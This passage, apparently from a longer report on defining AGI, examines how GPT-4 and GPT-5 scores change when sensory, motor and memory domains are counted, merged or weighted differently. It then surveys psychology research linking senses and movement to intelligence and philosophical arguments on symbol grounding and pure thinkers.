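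The 37.5% and 62.5% scores are only roughly text-only, because on-the-spot reasoning still includes 2 points for matrix puzzles shown as pictures, and retrieval includes naming pictures and sketching, apparently for 1 point each. Neither model seems to have earned any of these 4 points. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, and Khoja and Hiscott attribute its losses there to pictures. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluency, matching the number of fluency tasks that need only text. Removing the 4 points from the total raises the scores to 27/68 (39.7%) and 45/68 (66.2%).

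Speed is harder to separate. Both models scored zero on seven of the ten speed tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain that GPT-5 handles images and sound slowly. Removing all seven would raise GPT-5's score to 45/61, or 73.8%, but that removes too many, because some need only text. Testing long-term memory storage with text alone would probably not have raised either model's score, since both forgot everything between sessions.

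Counting these abilities changes the text-only theorem prover's score much more than GPT-5's. If the prover were perfect at everything it could attempt, it would score 100% on a text-only version of the test. On the full version it would score at most 68%, and somewhat less because it would also fail the picture and sound tasks in long-term memory storage and speed.

### Adding touch, smell and movement

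If the AGI Score also included a motor domain worth 10 points, and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's total would be 57/110, or 51.8%. If it instead included all four sensory and motor abilities that are on the CHC list but not in the AGI Score (smell, touch, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities), at 10 points each, and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, the total would be 57/140, or 40.7%.

The zeros are assumptions, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not test these abilities. GPT-5 has no body, but it might have managed some motor tasks if someone had connected it to a robot arm. With one extra domain, its total would range from 51.8% if it got no points there to 60.9% if it got full marks. With four, the range would be 40.7% to 69.3%. Its total would stay at 57% if it also averaged 57% in the new domains.

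It may also be unclear which system earned the points. AGI Society points out that several AI systems may together have abilities that no single one of them has. Its example is a proposed mathematical proof that came from a different OpenAI model, not from GPT-6 Astra. The same problem arises if a language model decides where a robot arm should go and separate software keeps the arm steady.

The total also depends on how many domains cover these abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that also draws on CHC theory but has one combined Sensory/Motor domain. A model gets 1 for a domain it covers, 0.5 for one it partly covers and 0 otherwise. A model that can see and hear but not move would presumably get 0.5 for the combined domain, and a model that can only see might get the same.

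Merging domains would change the AGI Score substantially. If vision, hearing, smell, touch, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities were six separate domains, and GPT-5 scored zero on the last four, its total would be 40.7%. If they were merged into one domain, scored as the average of the six, its total would be 54.1%, even though the abilities and results are the same.

| What counts | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
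|---|---|---|
| All ten domains, as published | 27.0% | 57.0% |
| Without vision | 30.0% | 58.9% |
| Without hearing | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Without vision and hearing | 33.8% | 58.8% |
| Also without non-text working memory | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Also without picture puzzles, picture naming and sketching | 39.7% | 66.2% |
| All ten domains plus one motor domain, scored at zero | 24.5% | 51.8% |
| All ten domains plus four sensory and motor domains, scored at zero | 19.3% | 40.7% |
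| The same abilities, with all six sensory and motor domains merged into one | 30.0% | 54.1% |

### Why some choices matter more than others

A short formula explains these changes. Suppose a system has n equally weighted domains and a mean score of m, so that its domain scores add up to nm. If one drops a domain in which it scored x, the new mean is

(nm − x)/(n − 1) = m + (m − x)/(n − 1)

If one instead adds a domain in which it scores y, the new mean is

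(nm + y)/(n + 1) = m + (y − m)/(n + 1)

If a model's mean score across n domains is m, dropping a domain with score x changes the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1), and adding a domain with score y changes it by (y − m)/(n + 1). GPT-5 has a mean of 57 across ten domains and scores 60 out of 100 on hearing, so dropping hearing lowers its mean by about 0.3 points ((57 − 60)/9). Adding a motor domain with a score of zero lowers it by about 5.2 points ((0 − 57)/11).

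How much dropping a domain changes a system's overall score depends on how far the domain's score is from the system's average. A system with the same score in every domain keeps that score whichever ones are counted, but one with uneven scores may gain or lose a lot. If a system averages m across n domains, dropping k domains with an average score of x changes its overall score by k(m − x)/(n − k). Dropping vision and hearing raises GPT-5's score by 1.75 points and raises the score of GPT-4, which scored zero in both, by 6.75 points.

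By the same formula, long-term memory affects GPT-5's total more than sight and hearing do. GPT-5 averaged 20 out of 100 in the two long-term memory domains, so dropping them would raise its score by 9.25 points, to 66.3%.

Jolakoski and colleagues found much the same when they used GPT-5's domain scores in a model of how AI might affect human thinking. They combined the scores into two groups, one for reasoning, working memory and speed and one for knowledge and long-term memory. They then used the two groups to calculate a ratio of machine to human ability. Their main version leaves out vision and hearing and gives a ratio of 0.543. Including both raises the ratio to 0.550 if they go in the reasoning group and lowers it to 0.516 if they go in the knowledge group. Dropping the two long-term memory domains raises it to 0.719.

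Their reason for leaving out vision and hearing is weak. They say CHC theory treats these as distinct from fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge, but they acknowledge that it also treats working memory, speed and mathematics as distinct, and they keep all three. The small effect is particular to GPT-5. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives a ratio of 0.24 without vision and hearing, and 0.21 or 0.17 with them.

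The effect of counting sight and hearing in 2026 models' scores depends on whether those abilities have improved as much as the others. A model that averaged 95% in the other eight domains but only matched GPT-5 in sight and hearing would score 86% with those two domains and 95% without them. If it also averaged 95% in sight and hearing, it would score 95% either way.

### When the choice reverses a ranking

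Leaving out vision and hearing can also change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose one system scores 90 in eight domains and 10 in both vision and hearing, while another scores 76 in all ten. The first system averages 74, which is lower than the second system's 76. Without vision and hearing, the first system averages 90 and the second still averages 76.

Changing the weights can have the same effect. If vision and hearing together have a weight of w, the first system averages 90 − 80w, which is above 76 when w is below 17.5%. Under equal weights, the two domains together count for 20%, so the first system loses. Merging them into a single perception domain would leave nine domains and reduce their combined weight to 11.1%. The first system would then average 81.1 and win, even though the test still included vision and hearing.

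No such change could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The ranking of two systems can reverse only if each is better than the other in some domain. That is more likely with models from rival companies, or with a model and a person, than with a model and its successor.

### Pass marks and stricter averages

If a definition requires a pass mark in every domain, a system that fails only in vision becomes an AGI once vision is dropped from the definition. The AGI Score has a similar requirement at the top of its scale, where only 100% signifies AGI. Below that, good results in one domain make up for bad results in another, so a system that cannot see might still score close to 90%. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a model's whole profile, not only its total.

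Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a plain average makes uneven systems look more general than they are, and proposes a family of stricter ones:

AGIₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

sᵢ is the score in domain i, and p controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. AGIₚ is the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) as p approaches 0, and the lowest domain score as p approaches negative infinity. Fourati's final measure is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The 58% is Fourati's figure for the ordinary average, one point above the published total.

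Whether sight and hearing count matters more under a stricter average. The invented system scores 90 in eight domains and 10 in the other two, vision and hearing. Including those two lowers its ordinary average from 90 to 74, its geometric mean from 90 to 58 and its harmonic mean from 90 to about 35.

Fourati holds that an AI with no perception or no long-term memory cannot be general, whatever its average score. Anyone who applies the stricter measure to all ten domains therefore assumes that a machine must see and hear to be general. Leaving out vision and hearing would not change whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 passes, because both would still score zero on long-term memory storage.

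### What the main composite indices count

Two widely used indices combine results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. People often use them to compare models' general ability, though neither defines AGI.

*Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes the firm's Intelligence Index as "primarily text-based" and says the firm tests image and speech inputs separately. Version 5.0 of the index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. None of these evaluations tests hearing or movement.

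Images have some effect on the index. One evaluation, GDP.pdf, asks questions about long professional documents. Every model receives the full extracted text, and models that accept images also receive pictures of the pages. A text-only model can still answer, but it may miss what the text does not record, such as the shape of a graph. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions, also supplies images to models that can use them (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). In a third evaluation, AA-Briefcase, models work through simulated business projects, and those with vision get a tool for viewing images. Vision can help models in these three evaluations, which make up 30% of the index, but it is not scored separately.

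When the weights are unequal, dropping a component with weight w and score x changes the average, m, by w(m − x)/(1 − w). GDP.pdf has a weight of 5%, so dropping it would raise a model's index by only about 1 point if the model scored 20 points lower on it than on the index as a whole.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Several of the benchmarks involve images or a computer screen, such as VPCT, which tests whether a model can predict where a ball in a picture will land, and OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. The index includes no audio benchmark and no test of controlling a robot.

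Epoch AI estimates how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another from models that have taken more than one of them, and gives a higher index to models that do well on the harder ones, so the formula for averages does not apply to this index. It can score a model that has taken only four of the benchmarks. A text-only model that has never taken VPCT is therefore scored on the tests it did take, rather than given a zero for VPCT. In the AGI Score, by contrast, GPT-4 lost 10 points in the visual domain alone because it could not see.

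Neither index runs the same model on the same benchmark with and without images, so neither isolates the effect of images on scores. Artificial Analysis sends page images to every model that can accept them, unless the images are too large to fit, and Epoch AI keeps only a model's best result on each benchmark.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives more evidence on the effect of changing the set of benchmarks. It rebuilt the index to place people as well as models on the scale. Most people do almost perfectly on VPCT and on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require finding the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, skilled people without specialist training scored 22%, below chance, while the best model scored 94.6%. Many models had the opposite pattern to people, and no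 single scale could fit both patterns. The one-scale version therefore left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including VPCT and ARC-AGI.

A second version kept all the benchmarks and used four scales. The best models scored above every group of people on the scale for scientific knowledge. On the scale that VPCT and ARC-AGI define most strongly, human experts were still ahead, though models had probably passed the average person. So whether models or experts rank first depends on the scale, as in the invented example.

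However, the scale that showed experts ahead is imperfect evidence about sight because it mixes seeing with abstract reasoning: the coloured grids of ARC-AGI can be given to a model as rows of numbers. The data were also sparse, covering only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. In four of the ten runs, the best models were still below the average person on that scale.

The experts' lead may also be out of date, because the analysis dates from August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to AGI Society, that model solved 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the series, in fewer actions than the median person.

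## How are the senses and movement related to intelligence in people?

Authors who base a definition of AGI on human abilities need to know how closely seeing, hearing and moving are connected with intelligence in people. Psychologists have examined whether people who do well on sensory and motor tests also do well on reasoning tests, and they have studied people who grew up without a sense or without normal movement.

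### Sensory discrimination

Francis Galton suggested in 1883 that able people are unusually good at detecting small differences in weight. The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, tested the idea on 24 children at a village school. He measured how well they could tell apart musical notes, shades of light and weights. He compared the results with three rankings of the children's intelligence, which covered cleverness in school and common sense outside it. The average correlation was 0.38, but Spearman concluded that the true correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination was practically perfect.

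He got from 0.38 to 1 by correcting for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. To show that his method worked, he had a man and a woman shoot at numbered bands on a target. Both aimed at the same series of bands, but they often missed, so the numbers they hit had a correlation of only 0.52. The man's own rounds correlated 0.74 with one another and the woman's 0.36. Spearman's formula uses these figures to estimate how similar their aims were:

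corrected correlation = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ · r₂₂)

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two people's hits, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the correlations between each person's own rounds. The formula gives 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is correct. For the schoolchildren, the intelligence rankings correlated 0.55 with one another and the sensory tests 0.25, so the corrected figure is 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or 1.02, although a true correlation cannot be higher than 1. Two other versions of the calculation gave about 1.04 and 0.96, and Spearman took the average, which was about 1.

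This result is fragile because so few children were tested. The corrected figure would have been 0.87 if the sensory tests had correlated 0.35 with one another instead of 0.25, and 1.32 if they had correlated 0.15, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

The formula also treats whatever is particular to one sense as error. In the target example, a difference between two rounds by the same person really was error, but a child who is good with notes and bad with weights may simply have a good ear. Spearman's result therefore concerns only what the three tests of hearing, sight and touch had in common. He estimated that general intelligence accounted for 89% of the differences in pitch discrimination among boys who took music lessons, but only 32% of the differences in telling shades of light apart and 19% for weights. He warned that the last two figures were uncertain.

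Later researchers who looked at one sense at a time found much weaker correlations. Acton and Schroeder (2001), in *Sensory discrimination as related to general intelligence*, tested 899 people and found that general intelligence correlated 0.21 with pitch discrimination and 0.31 with colour discrimination. Deary, Bell and colleagues (2004), in *Sensory discrimination and intelligence*, pointed out that such figures don't refute Spearman, because his claim was about what the senses share. They instead estimated the correlation between general intelligence and the factor shared by the sensory tests, which was 0.92 in a new sample of schoolchildren and 0.68 in Acton and Schroeder's data. Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence Between the General Ability to Discriminate Sensory Stimuli and General Intelligence*, used the same kind of analysis on 1,330 children aged 5 to 10 and found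 a correlation of 0.78.

These correlations are high but short of perfect. One of 0.78 means that the two factors share about 61% of their variation (0.78 squared).

People also seem unlikely to have a single general ability to discriminate between stimuli. *Visual, auditory, and temporal sensorimotor discrimination abilities* analysed the results of 234 young adults on 33 tasks and found that judging time was partly separate from other visual discrimination. Jastrzębski's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Dyskryminacja sensoryczna i jej miejsce w strukturze zdolności poznawczych człowieka* ("Sensory discrimination and its place in the structure of human cognitive abilities"), found three independent factors: judging time through any sense, discriminating visual features and discriminating features of sound. Working memory accounted for everything the three had in common and for their connection with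 intelligence. Jastrzębski concluded that sensory discrimination is neither one ability nor the same thing as intelligence.

### The role of attention

Tsukahara, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control*, studied why people who reason well also tend to notice small differences. They gave 331 adults aged 18 to 35 four discrimination tasks, comparing the pitch or loudness of two tones, the length of two lines or the size of two circles. The computer adjusted the difficulty to find the smallest difference each person could detect. The same people took tests of reasoning, working memory and attention control, the ability to concentrate on a goal and ignore distractions. In one of the attention tests, something flashed on one side of a screen and people had to look at the other side.

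Tsukahara and colleagues found that attention control correlated almost perfectly with sensory discrimination. Once they accounted for attention control, reasoning and working memory no longer predicted how well people could tell tones and shapes apart. A second study, of 392 people, found the same result using three hearing tasks and better measures of attention. Because the attention tests were visual and the discrimination tests relied mainly or entirely on hearing, good eyesight or good hearing cannot explain the connection.

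The tasks also differed in how strongly they related to reasoning. In one analysis, pitch discrimination had a loading of 0.53 on the factor defined by the reasoning tests, ignoring the minus sign that arises because lower thresholds are better scores. The loadings for line length and circle size were only 0.12 and 0.06. Tsukahara and colleagues suggest this may be because the lines and circles appeared in pairs, while the pitch tones came one after the other, so people had to remember the first while listening to the second. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people also heard the tones in the loudness task one at a time, and that task had a loading of only 0.21.

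Tsukahara and colleagues attribute the connection to attention, and Jastrzębski attributes it to working memory. Neither can establish causation, because both rely on correlations between tests taken at about the same time. But attention and working memory are general capacities that people also use in tasks that need no fine sensory judgement. Burgoyne et al. (2022), from the same laboratory as Tsukahara, report that attention control loads more heavily on g, the general factor, than the other broad abilities they modelled. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework lists attention separately from perception, so much of what Spearman found could be classified under attention.

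### Touch

There is less evidence on touch. In 1993 John Carroll, one of the psychologists behind CHC theory, complained that information about touch and limb sense was "meager". Partly in response, Roberts et al. (1997), in *Charting the Cognitive Sphere*, gave 195 people eight measures of these senses and 27 measures of cognitive ability and mental speed. The touch and limb-sense measures formed a single factor with tests of visualisation. They also had much in common with fluid reasoning, but little with acquired knowledge.

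People may picture an object while they feel it, so a test of touch could partly test spatial imagination. The brain may also use some of the same processes to work out shapes from sight and from touch. Either way, the result makes it harder to justify the AGI Score's choice to count visual processing but not touch. However, a larger study might have separated the two abilities.

### Motor ability

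US Air Force studies of who would make a good pilot found more overlap among motor and cognitive abilities than psychologists had long assumed. Psychologists had thought of motor ability as separate from cognitive ability, and as a collection of unrelated skills.

Ree and Carretta (1992), in *The Correlation of Cognitive and Psychomotor Tests*, gave 354 recruits three computer tests with joysticks. In one, recruits used both hands to keep a circle on a moving aeroplane. In another, they kept a cross centred with one hand and a bar centred with the other. In the third, they kept cross-hairs on a target, and later also cancelled digits that appeared on the screen. The scores correlated with g at 0.30 on average. The Air Force had already turned away many people with low test scores, which weakens correlations among those it accepted. Correcting for this raised the average to 0.53, and correcting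 for measurement error as well raised it to 0.73.

The result depends heavily on how one measures g. The 1992 estimate used ten aptitude tests, including tests of electronics and car repair. *Correlation of General Cognitive Ability and Psychomotor Tracking Tests* (Ree and Carretta, 1995), which seems to reanalyze the same recruits, used only two mathematical and two verbal tests, because not everyone learns the subjects that the other six cover. The motor scores then had an average loading of only 0.34 on g, compared with 0.82 for the cognitive tests. This 0.34 is not directly comparable with 0.73. A more comparable figure, the average correlation between each motor score and the best combination of aptitude tests, also fell, from 0.50 with all ten tests to 0.34 with four.

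One reason for the drop is probably that the ten tests included mechanical comprehension, which had correlated more strongly with the joystick scores than any other aptitude test. Similarly, Carretta and Ree (1997), in *Expanding the Nexus of Cognitive and Psychomotor Abilities*, found that motor skill and technical knowledge formed a joint factor, separate from g, in 429 recruits. People who enjoy repairing engines may get more practice with tools and controls, which would connect motor skill with technical knowledge without either being a matter of general reasoning.

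Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre (1999), in *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability*, gave 161 people a wider range of motor tests, using a joystick and pedals, and found one general motor factor. It correlated 0.67 with general cognitive ability, which they interpret largely as working memory, and 0.32 with a separate ability to judge time. Together these account for about 55% of the differences in general motor ability (0.67² + 0.32²). The other 45% was not just measurement error. Chaiken and colleagues suggest that they may have failed to measure some other relevant cognitive ability, or that motor ability may be partly separate from cognitive ability.

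The tests that depended most on the general motor factor required people to follow different rules with two limbs at once, which is hard without a good working memory. Memory didn't become less important as people learned the task. Over seven sessions, people improved from shooting down 31% of the helicopters in one game to 79%, but the connection between motor performance and general cognitive ability hardly changed. Mental speed became more important, perhaps because people who have learned what to do are limited by how fast they can do it.

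Cucina (2023) found a much weaker connection between g and accuracy in shooting real firearms. In four datasets covering 22,525 people, the corrected correlations were only 0.16 to 0.19, so g accounted for less than 4% of the differences in accuracy. Shooting may depend more on a steady hand and less on following several rules at once. Chaiken and colleagues did not emphasize strength, stamina, steadiness or dexterity in their definition of motor tasks, and they suggest that these qualities may be why people think of motor and cognitive abilities as distinct.

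Drawing involves both reasoning and movement. Brooks (2009), in *Structural Extension of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Cross-Battery Approach*, compared how well 3,015 people aged 5 to 97 copied geometric figures with their scores on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. Copying correlated moderately with visual-spatial processing, but the factor analyses also suggested a separate visual-motor ability. Brooks recommends using the copying test alongside the Stanford-Binet to measure visual processing more fully. On this view, some hand control would count towards visual processing, a CHC ability that most AGI definitions based on psychology already include.

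Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies does not settle whether motor abilities are cognitive. In the chapter *Psychomotor Abilities*, he explains that he had not intended to cover physical and motor abilities, but that motor factors turned up because many of the studies included motor tests. He had therefore chosen to leave them out before he saw the results. He opens the chapter with the psychologist Paul Fitts's remark that sharp distinctions between cognitive and motor processes "serve no useful purpose".

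The table below compares the correlations for individual tests with those researchers obtained by correcting for error or comparing underlying factors. A dash means the comparison does not apply or no single figure is available.

| Study | People | Ability | Individual tests | Corrected, or between factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 24 children | Pitch, light and weight discrimination | 0.38 | About 1 |
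| Acton and Schroeder, reanalysed by Deary and colleagues | 899 people | Sensory discrimination | 0.21 (pitch), 0.31 (colour) | 0.68 |
| Deary and colleagues | Schoolchildren | Sensory discrimination | – | 0.92 |
| Meyer and colleagues | 1,330 children | Sensory discrimination | – | 0.78 |
| Ree and Carretta, ten aptitude tests | 354 recruits | Joystick control | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Chaiken and colleagues | 161 young adults | General motor ability | – | 0.67 |
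| Cucina | 22,525 people | Firearms accuracy | – | 0.16 to 0.19 |

### Why a correlation does not make an ability part of intelligence

Two things can correlate because both depend on a third. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. A third factor can also hide a positive correlation, as age did in one of Spearman's groups. People with finer senses seemed to be less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.25, but after he corrected for measurement error and age, the correlation was +0.41.

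A sensory or motor task can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with the senses or muscles. Someone who works two joysticks by different rules has to keep both rules in mind, so their performance partly depends on working memory. The AGI Score already counts working memory separately, so adding the joystick task because it correlates with intelligence would partly count working memory twice.

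The 45% that working memory and timing leave unexplained in Chaiken and colleagues' study is closer to motor ability itself. By construction, this part does not correlate with the general cognitive factor, g. That does not place it outside intelligence, because part of every broad ability in the CHC hierarchy is also uncorrelated with g. For example, people with equal g still differ in visual processing, and CHC theory counts those differences as differences in ability. We therefore cannot use correlations with g to decide whether motor ability belongs on the list.

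The correlations also describe people, who all have the same kind of brain and develop their abilities together. Poor health or too little sleep can affect a person's reasoning, hearing and coordination at once. An engineer, by contrast, can build a machine with excellent reasoning and no hearing. Studying people who grew up without a particular sense is a more useful way to find out whether reasoning needs that sense.

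### Blind people

The nonverbal parts of intelligence tests mostly use pictures, so psychologists usually give blind people only the verbal parts. Blind children who have no other disability generally score about as well as sighted children on these, and often do better at repeating lists of digits. The average for all blind children is lower, partly because some causes of blindness, such as very premature birth, can also damage the brain. The evidence on blind people's nonverbal reasoning is weaker, because few good tests use touch and people differ in how much they have practiced exploring shapes by hand.

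Sight seems to make early learning easier. Blind babies tend to start reaching for objects and crawling later than sighted babies, because they cannot see anything to reach for. But this delay does not prevent them from becoming capable adults, and blind people have become mathematicians, lawyers and programmers.

People born blind also know a good deal about how things look, though the philosopher John Locke thought they could not understand colour. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes research since the 1980s which found that blind people's judgements of which colours are similar often agree quite closely with sighted people's, but vary more.

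In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people for the usual colours of things, and how likely two examples of the same thing were to share a colour. Sighted people agreed with one another about the usual colours more than blind people did, but the two groups did equally well at judging whether two examples would share a colour. Both knew that two strawberries or two fire engines probably have the same colour but that two pairs of trousers may not. They also gave similar reasons, such as how plants grow or why a vehicle needs to be visible.

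Blind participants were sometimes wrong about a colour but gave a sensible explanation for the one they named. Almost all the sighted participants said that polar bears are white so that they blend in with the snow, while some blind participants said that they are black so that they absorb heat. A polar bear's skin is in fact black, but seeing one would have shown them that its fur is not.

These results show that people can learn about colour without seeing it, but not that blind people know what red looks like, which may require having seen it. Blind people also learn about colour largely from what sighted people say, so their knowledge still depends on other people's sight.

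### Deaf people and access to language

Deafness, unlike blindness, often deprives a child of language. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who usually don't know a sign language when the child is born. Unless the family learns one quickly, or a hearing device gives the child good access to speech, the child may spend several years with little language of any kind. Deaf children whose parents sign have a full language from birth.

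Deaf people without other disabilities score close to the hearing average on nonverbal reasoning tests. They tend to score lower on verbal tests, but these are usually in a spoken language or its written form. A deaf person who has had little access to English may do badly on an English vocabulary test for the same reason that a French speaker would. A low score is therefore a poor measure of general verbal ability, and a fairer test would use the person's sign language.

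Comparing deaf children with and without early sign language helps separate the effects of deafness from those of missing language. Deaf children who sign from birth reach the main stages of language at about the same ages as hearing children learning speech. They also learn at about the usual age that other people can have false beliefs, such as thinking a toy is still where they left it after it has been moved. Deaf children who get a language late tend to understand this later, and people who do not learn a first language until well into childhood often have lasting difficulty with grammar.

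Both groups are deaf, so deafness alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because deaf children of deaf parents usually have inherited deafness, while some other deaf children lost their hearing through an illness, such as meningitis, that can also harm the brain. But children with healthy brains can also develop late if they lack early language. The evidence suggests that people's intelligence depends more on having a language than on which sense they use to learn it.

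### Children who can hardly move

Cerebral palsy is the most common cause of severe movement problems in childhood, but it is a poor test of whether thinking depends on movement. Its cause, damage to the developing brain or abnormal brain development, can also affect thinking directly. Many people with cerebral palsy have an intellectual disability, but many do not, including some who can barely control their limbs or speech.

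Conditions that mainly affect muscles, joints or limbs are more informative. In spinal muscular atrophy, the nerve cells that control the muscles die, and many children with the intermediate form can sit but never walk. They generally score in the normal range on intelligence tests, as do most children born with missing limbs and no brain abnormality. These children did not need to crawl, walk or handle objects in the usual way in order to learn to reason.

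The results are less clear for the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, in which untreated babies never sit up. Some studies have found delays in language and thinking, but children who cannot speak or point are hard to test, and illness or poor breathing may affect the results. Even these children can usually move their eyes, and people bring them objects and carry them around, so they provide evidence about growing up with very little movement rather than none.

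Adults who become paralysed, such as Stephen Hawking, are weaker evidence on this question because they learned to think before they lost the ability to move.

### Helen Keller

The American author Helen Keller is often cited as proof that a person can become highly educated without sight or hearing. But she could see and hear until an illness at 19 months, by which time she had begun to speak. She later recalled that she had kept a version of the word "water" after the illness.

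Keller also communicated with her family through dozens of gestures before her formal education began. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived when Keller was six and spelled words into her hand. Within weeks, Keller had connected the spelling of "water" with the water running over her other hand. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904.

Helen Keller's life shows that someone who loses their sight and hearing early can learn a language and gain a university education through touch. But she could see and hear for her first 19 months, which may have helped. Laura Bridgman, who learned English by touch half a century earlier, also lost her sight and hearing at about two. People who are deafblind from birth would be better evidence, but they are rare, and many of the conditions that cause deafblindness, such as rubella during pregnancy, can also damage the brain. If such a person has trouble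 learning a language, it may be impossible to tell whether the cause is the missing senses, brain damage or a lack of suitable teaching.

### The senses that remain

Everyone in these studies still had some senses. A blind child can hear a parent speak and feel the shape of a cup. A deaf child can see a parent sign, and a child who cannot walk can watch other children walk. Keller had touch, smell, taste and movement, so she could explore a room and recognise people by their hands. No study has found a person who grew up without any senses and could still reason, and someone with no senses would have no way to learn a language or answer questions.

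People's brains also evolved in animals that could sense and move. A child born blind inherits a brain organised in ways that help the child deal with space, objects and other people, whichever senses are available. In people who are blind from birth, parts of the brain that normally process sight respond to braille and speech instead. A machine inherits none of this, so a sense that a child can do without might still be useful, or even necessary, for training a machine.

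The human cases are therefore strong evidence that general intelligence can develop without any one of sight, hearing or normal movement. They do not show that a mind could develop with no senses at all.

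## Can there be general intelligence without senses or a body?

Studies of people have not settled whether a mind could do without senses altogether, a question philosophers have long argued about. Thomas Aquinas held that everything in the human intellect was previously in the senses, while René Descartes held that the pure intellect thinks independently of them. Since 1990, much of the argument has been about whether the symbols that computers process can mean anything.

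### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Someone trying to learn Chinese this way as a first language could not, because each meaningless symbol would lead only to more meaningless symbols. Harnad thought that a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

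He argued that connecting a camera to the program would not be enough, because the program would still have to work out which things in the picture its symbols refer to, and that is most of what needs explaining. He proposed building meaning up from the senses. The system first keeps copies of the patterns that objects make on its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it has learned "horse" and "stripes", it can combine them to define "zebra". A person who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one at first sight from that definition. Only some words need a direct connection to the senses, and the rest can get their meaning from those words.

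Harnad's dictionary example still seems to apply to text-only language models, although he was criticising programs that follow explicit rules. Modern language models are neural networks, which he did not count as symbol systems, and he suggested using a neural network to learn the features of horses. But his network would learn from sensor data, whereas a text-only model learns only from text.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that Harnad has since extended the criticism to models trained on images. In 2024 he argued that such a model only swaps a Chinese-Chinese dictionary for a Chinese-image one, because it encodes the images statistically and does not perceive them. This is hard to reconcile with his 1990 proposal, since a network that learns to label photographs does something quite similar to attaching "horse" to a pattern on a sensor. Such a network still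 lacks the ability to manipulate horses and other objects, which is also on Harnad's 1990 list of the things people can do.

Harnad's argument supports treating the senses as a constitutive requirement for general intelligence, because he thinks a connection to them is part of what makes a symbol mean something to the system that uses it. He also gives them a role in development, since the system has to learn most of the relevant features from experience, though he allows that some may be innate.

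### From meaning to thought

The philosopher David Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, draws an argument about thinking from Harnad's problem and from similar claims by later critics of language models:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Harnad's problem is about meaning, so the argument also assumes that thinking and meaning go together in AI systems. It applies to AGI only if general intelligence requires genuine thought, and not every definition of AGI requires that. OpenAI's, for example, is about the work a system can do, whether or not its processing counts as thought.

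Premise 1 depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers points out that a typical sense brings in information from outside, involves a certain kind of experience and represents things in an analogue way, like a picture rather than a sentence. If bringing in information is enough, a language model has a sense because it receives text, so premise 1 is false. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework likewise counts receiving text as a form of perception. If a sense has to involve experience or picture-like representation, premise 1 is arguably true of text-only models.

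Chalmers argues mainly against premise 2, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. The thesis is that anyone who thinks at a certain time must have been able to sense at that time or earlier. It covers every possible thinker, so one possible exception would refute it. Aquinas and Aristotle accepted it for humans but not for angels.

Because the thesis refers to the past, it allows that someone who has lost every sense can still think. It therefore looks like a developmental requirement, though an unusually strong one. A case from the philosopher Peter Unger raises a difficulty for the thesis. In it, an exact duplicate of such a person comes into existence out of nowhere. The duplicate has never sensed anything, but it is hard to see why it could not think if the original can. A defender of the thesis could reply that both need some sense-like capacity now, such as visual imagery. That would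 be a constitutive requirement, which Chalmers also aims to refute.

### Pure thinkers

Chalmers calls a being that can think, but has never been able to sense and has no imagery, a pure thinker. Avicenna (Ibn Sina) described something close to one in the eleventh century. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, with his eyes covered, floating in still air with his limbs apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought this man would know that he existed without knowing that he had a body. He is not quite a pure thinker, because his eyes would work if someone uncovered them and he might still feel his own heartbeat. Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs, which judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. His argument then runs as follows:

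1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless there is a defeater, meaning something that undermines either its conceivability or the step from conceivable to possible.
3. There is no compelling defeater.
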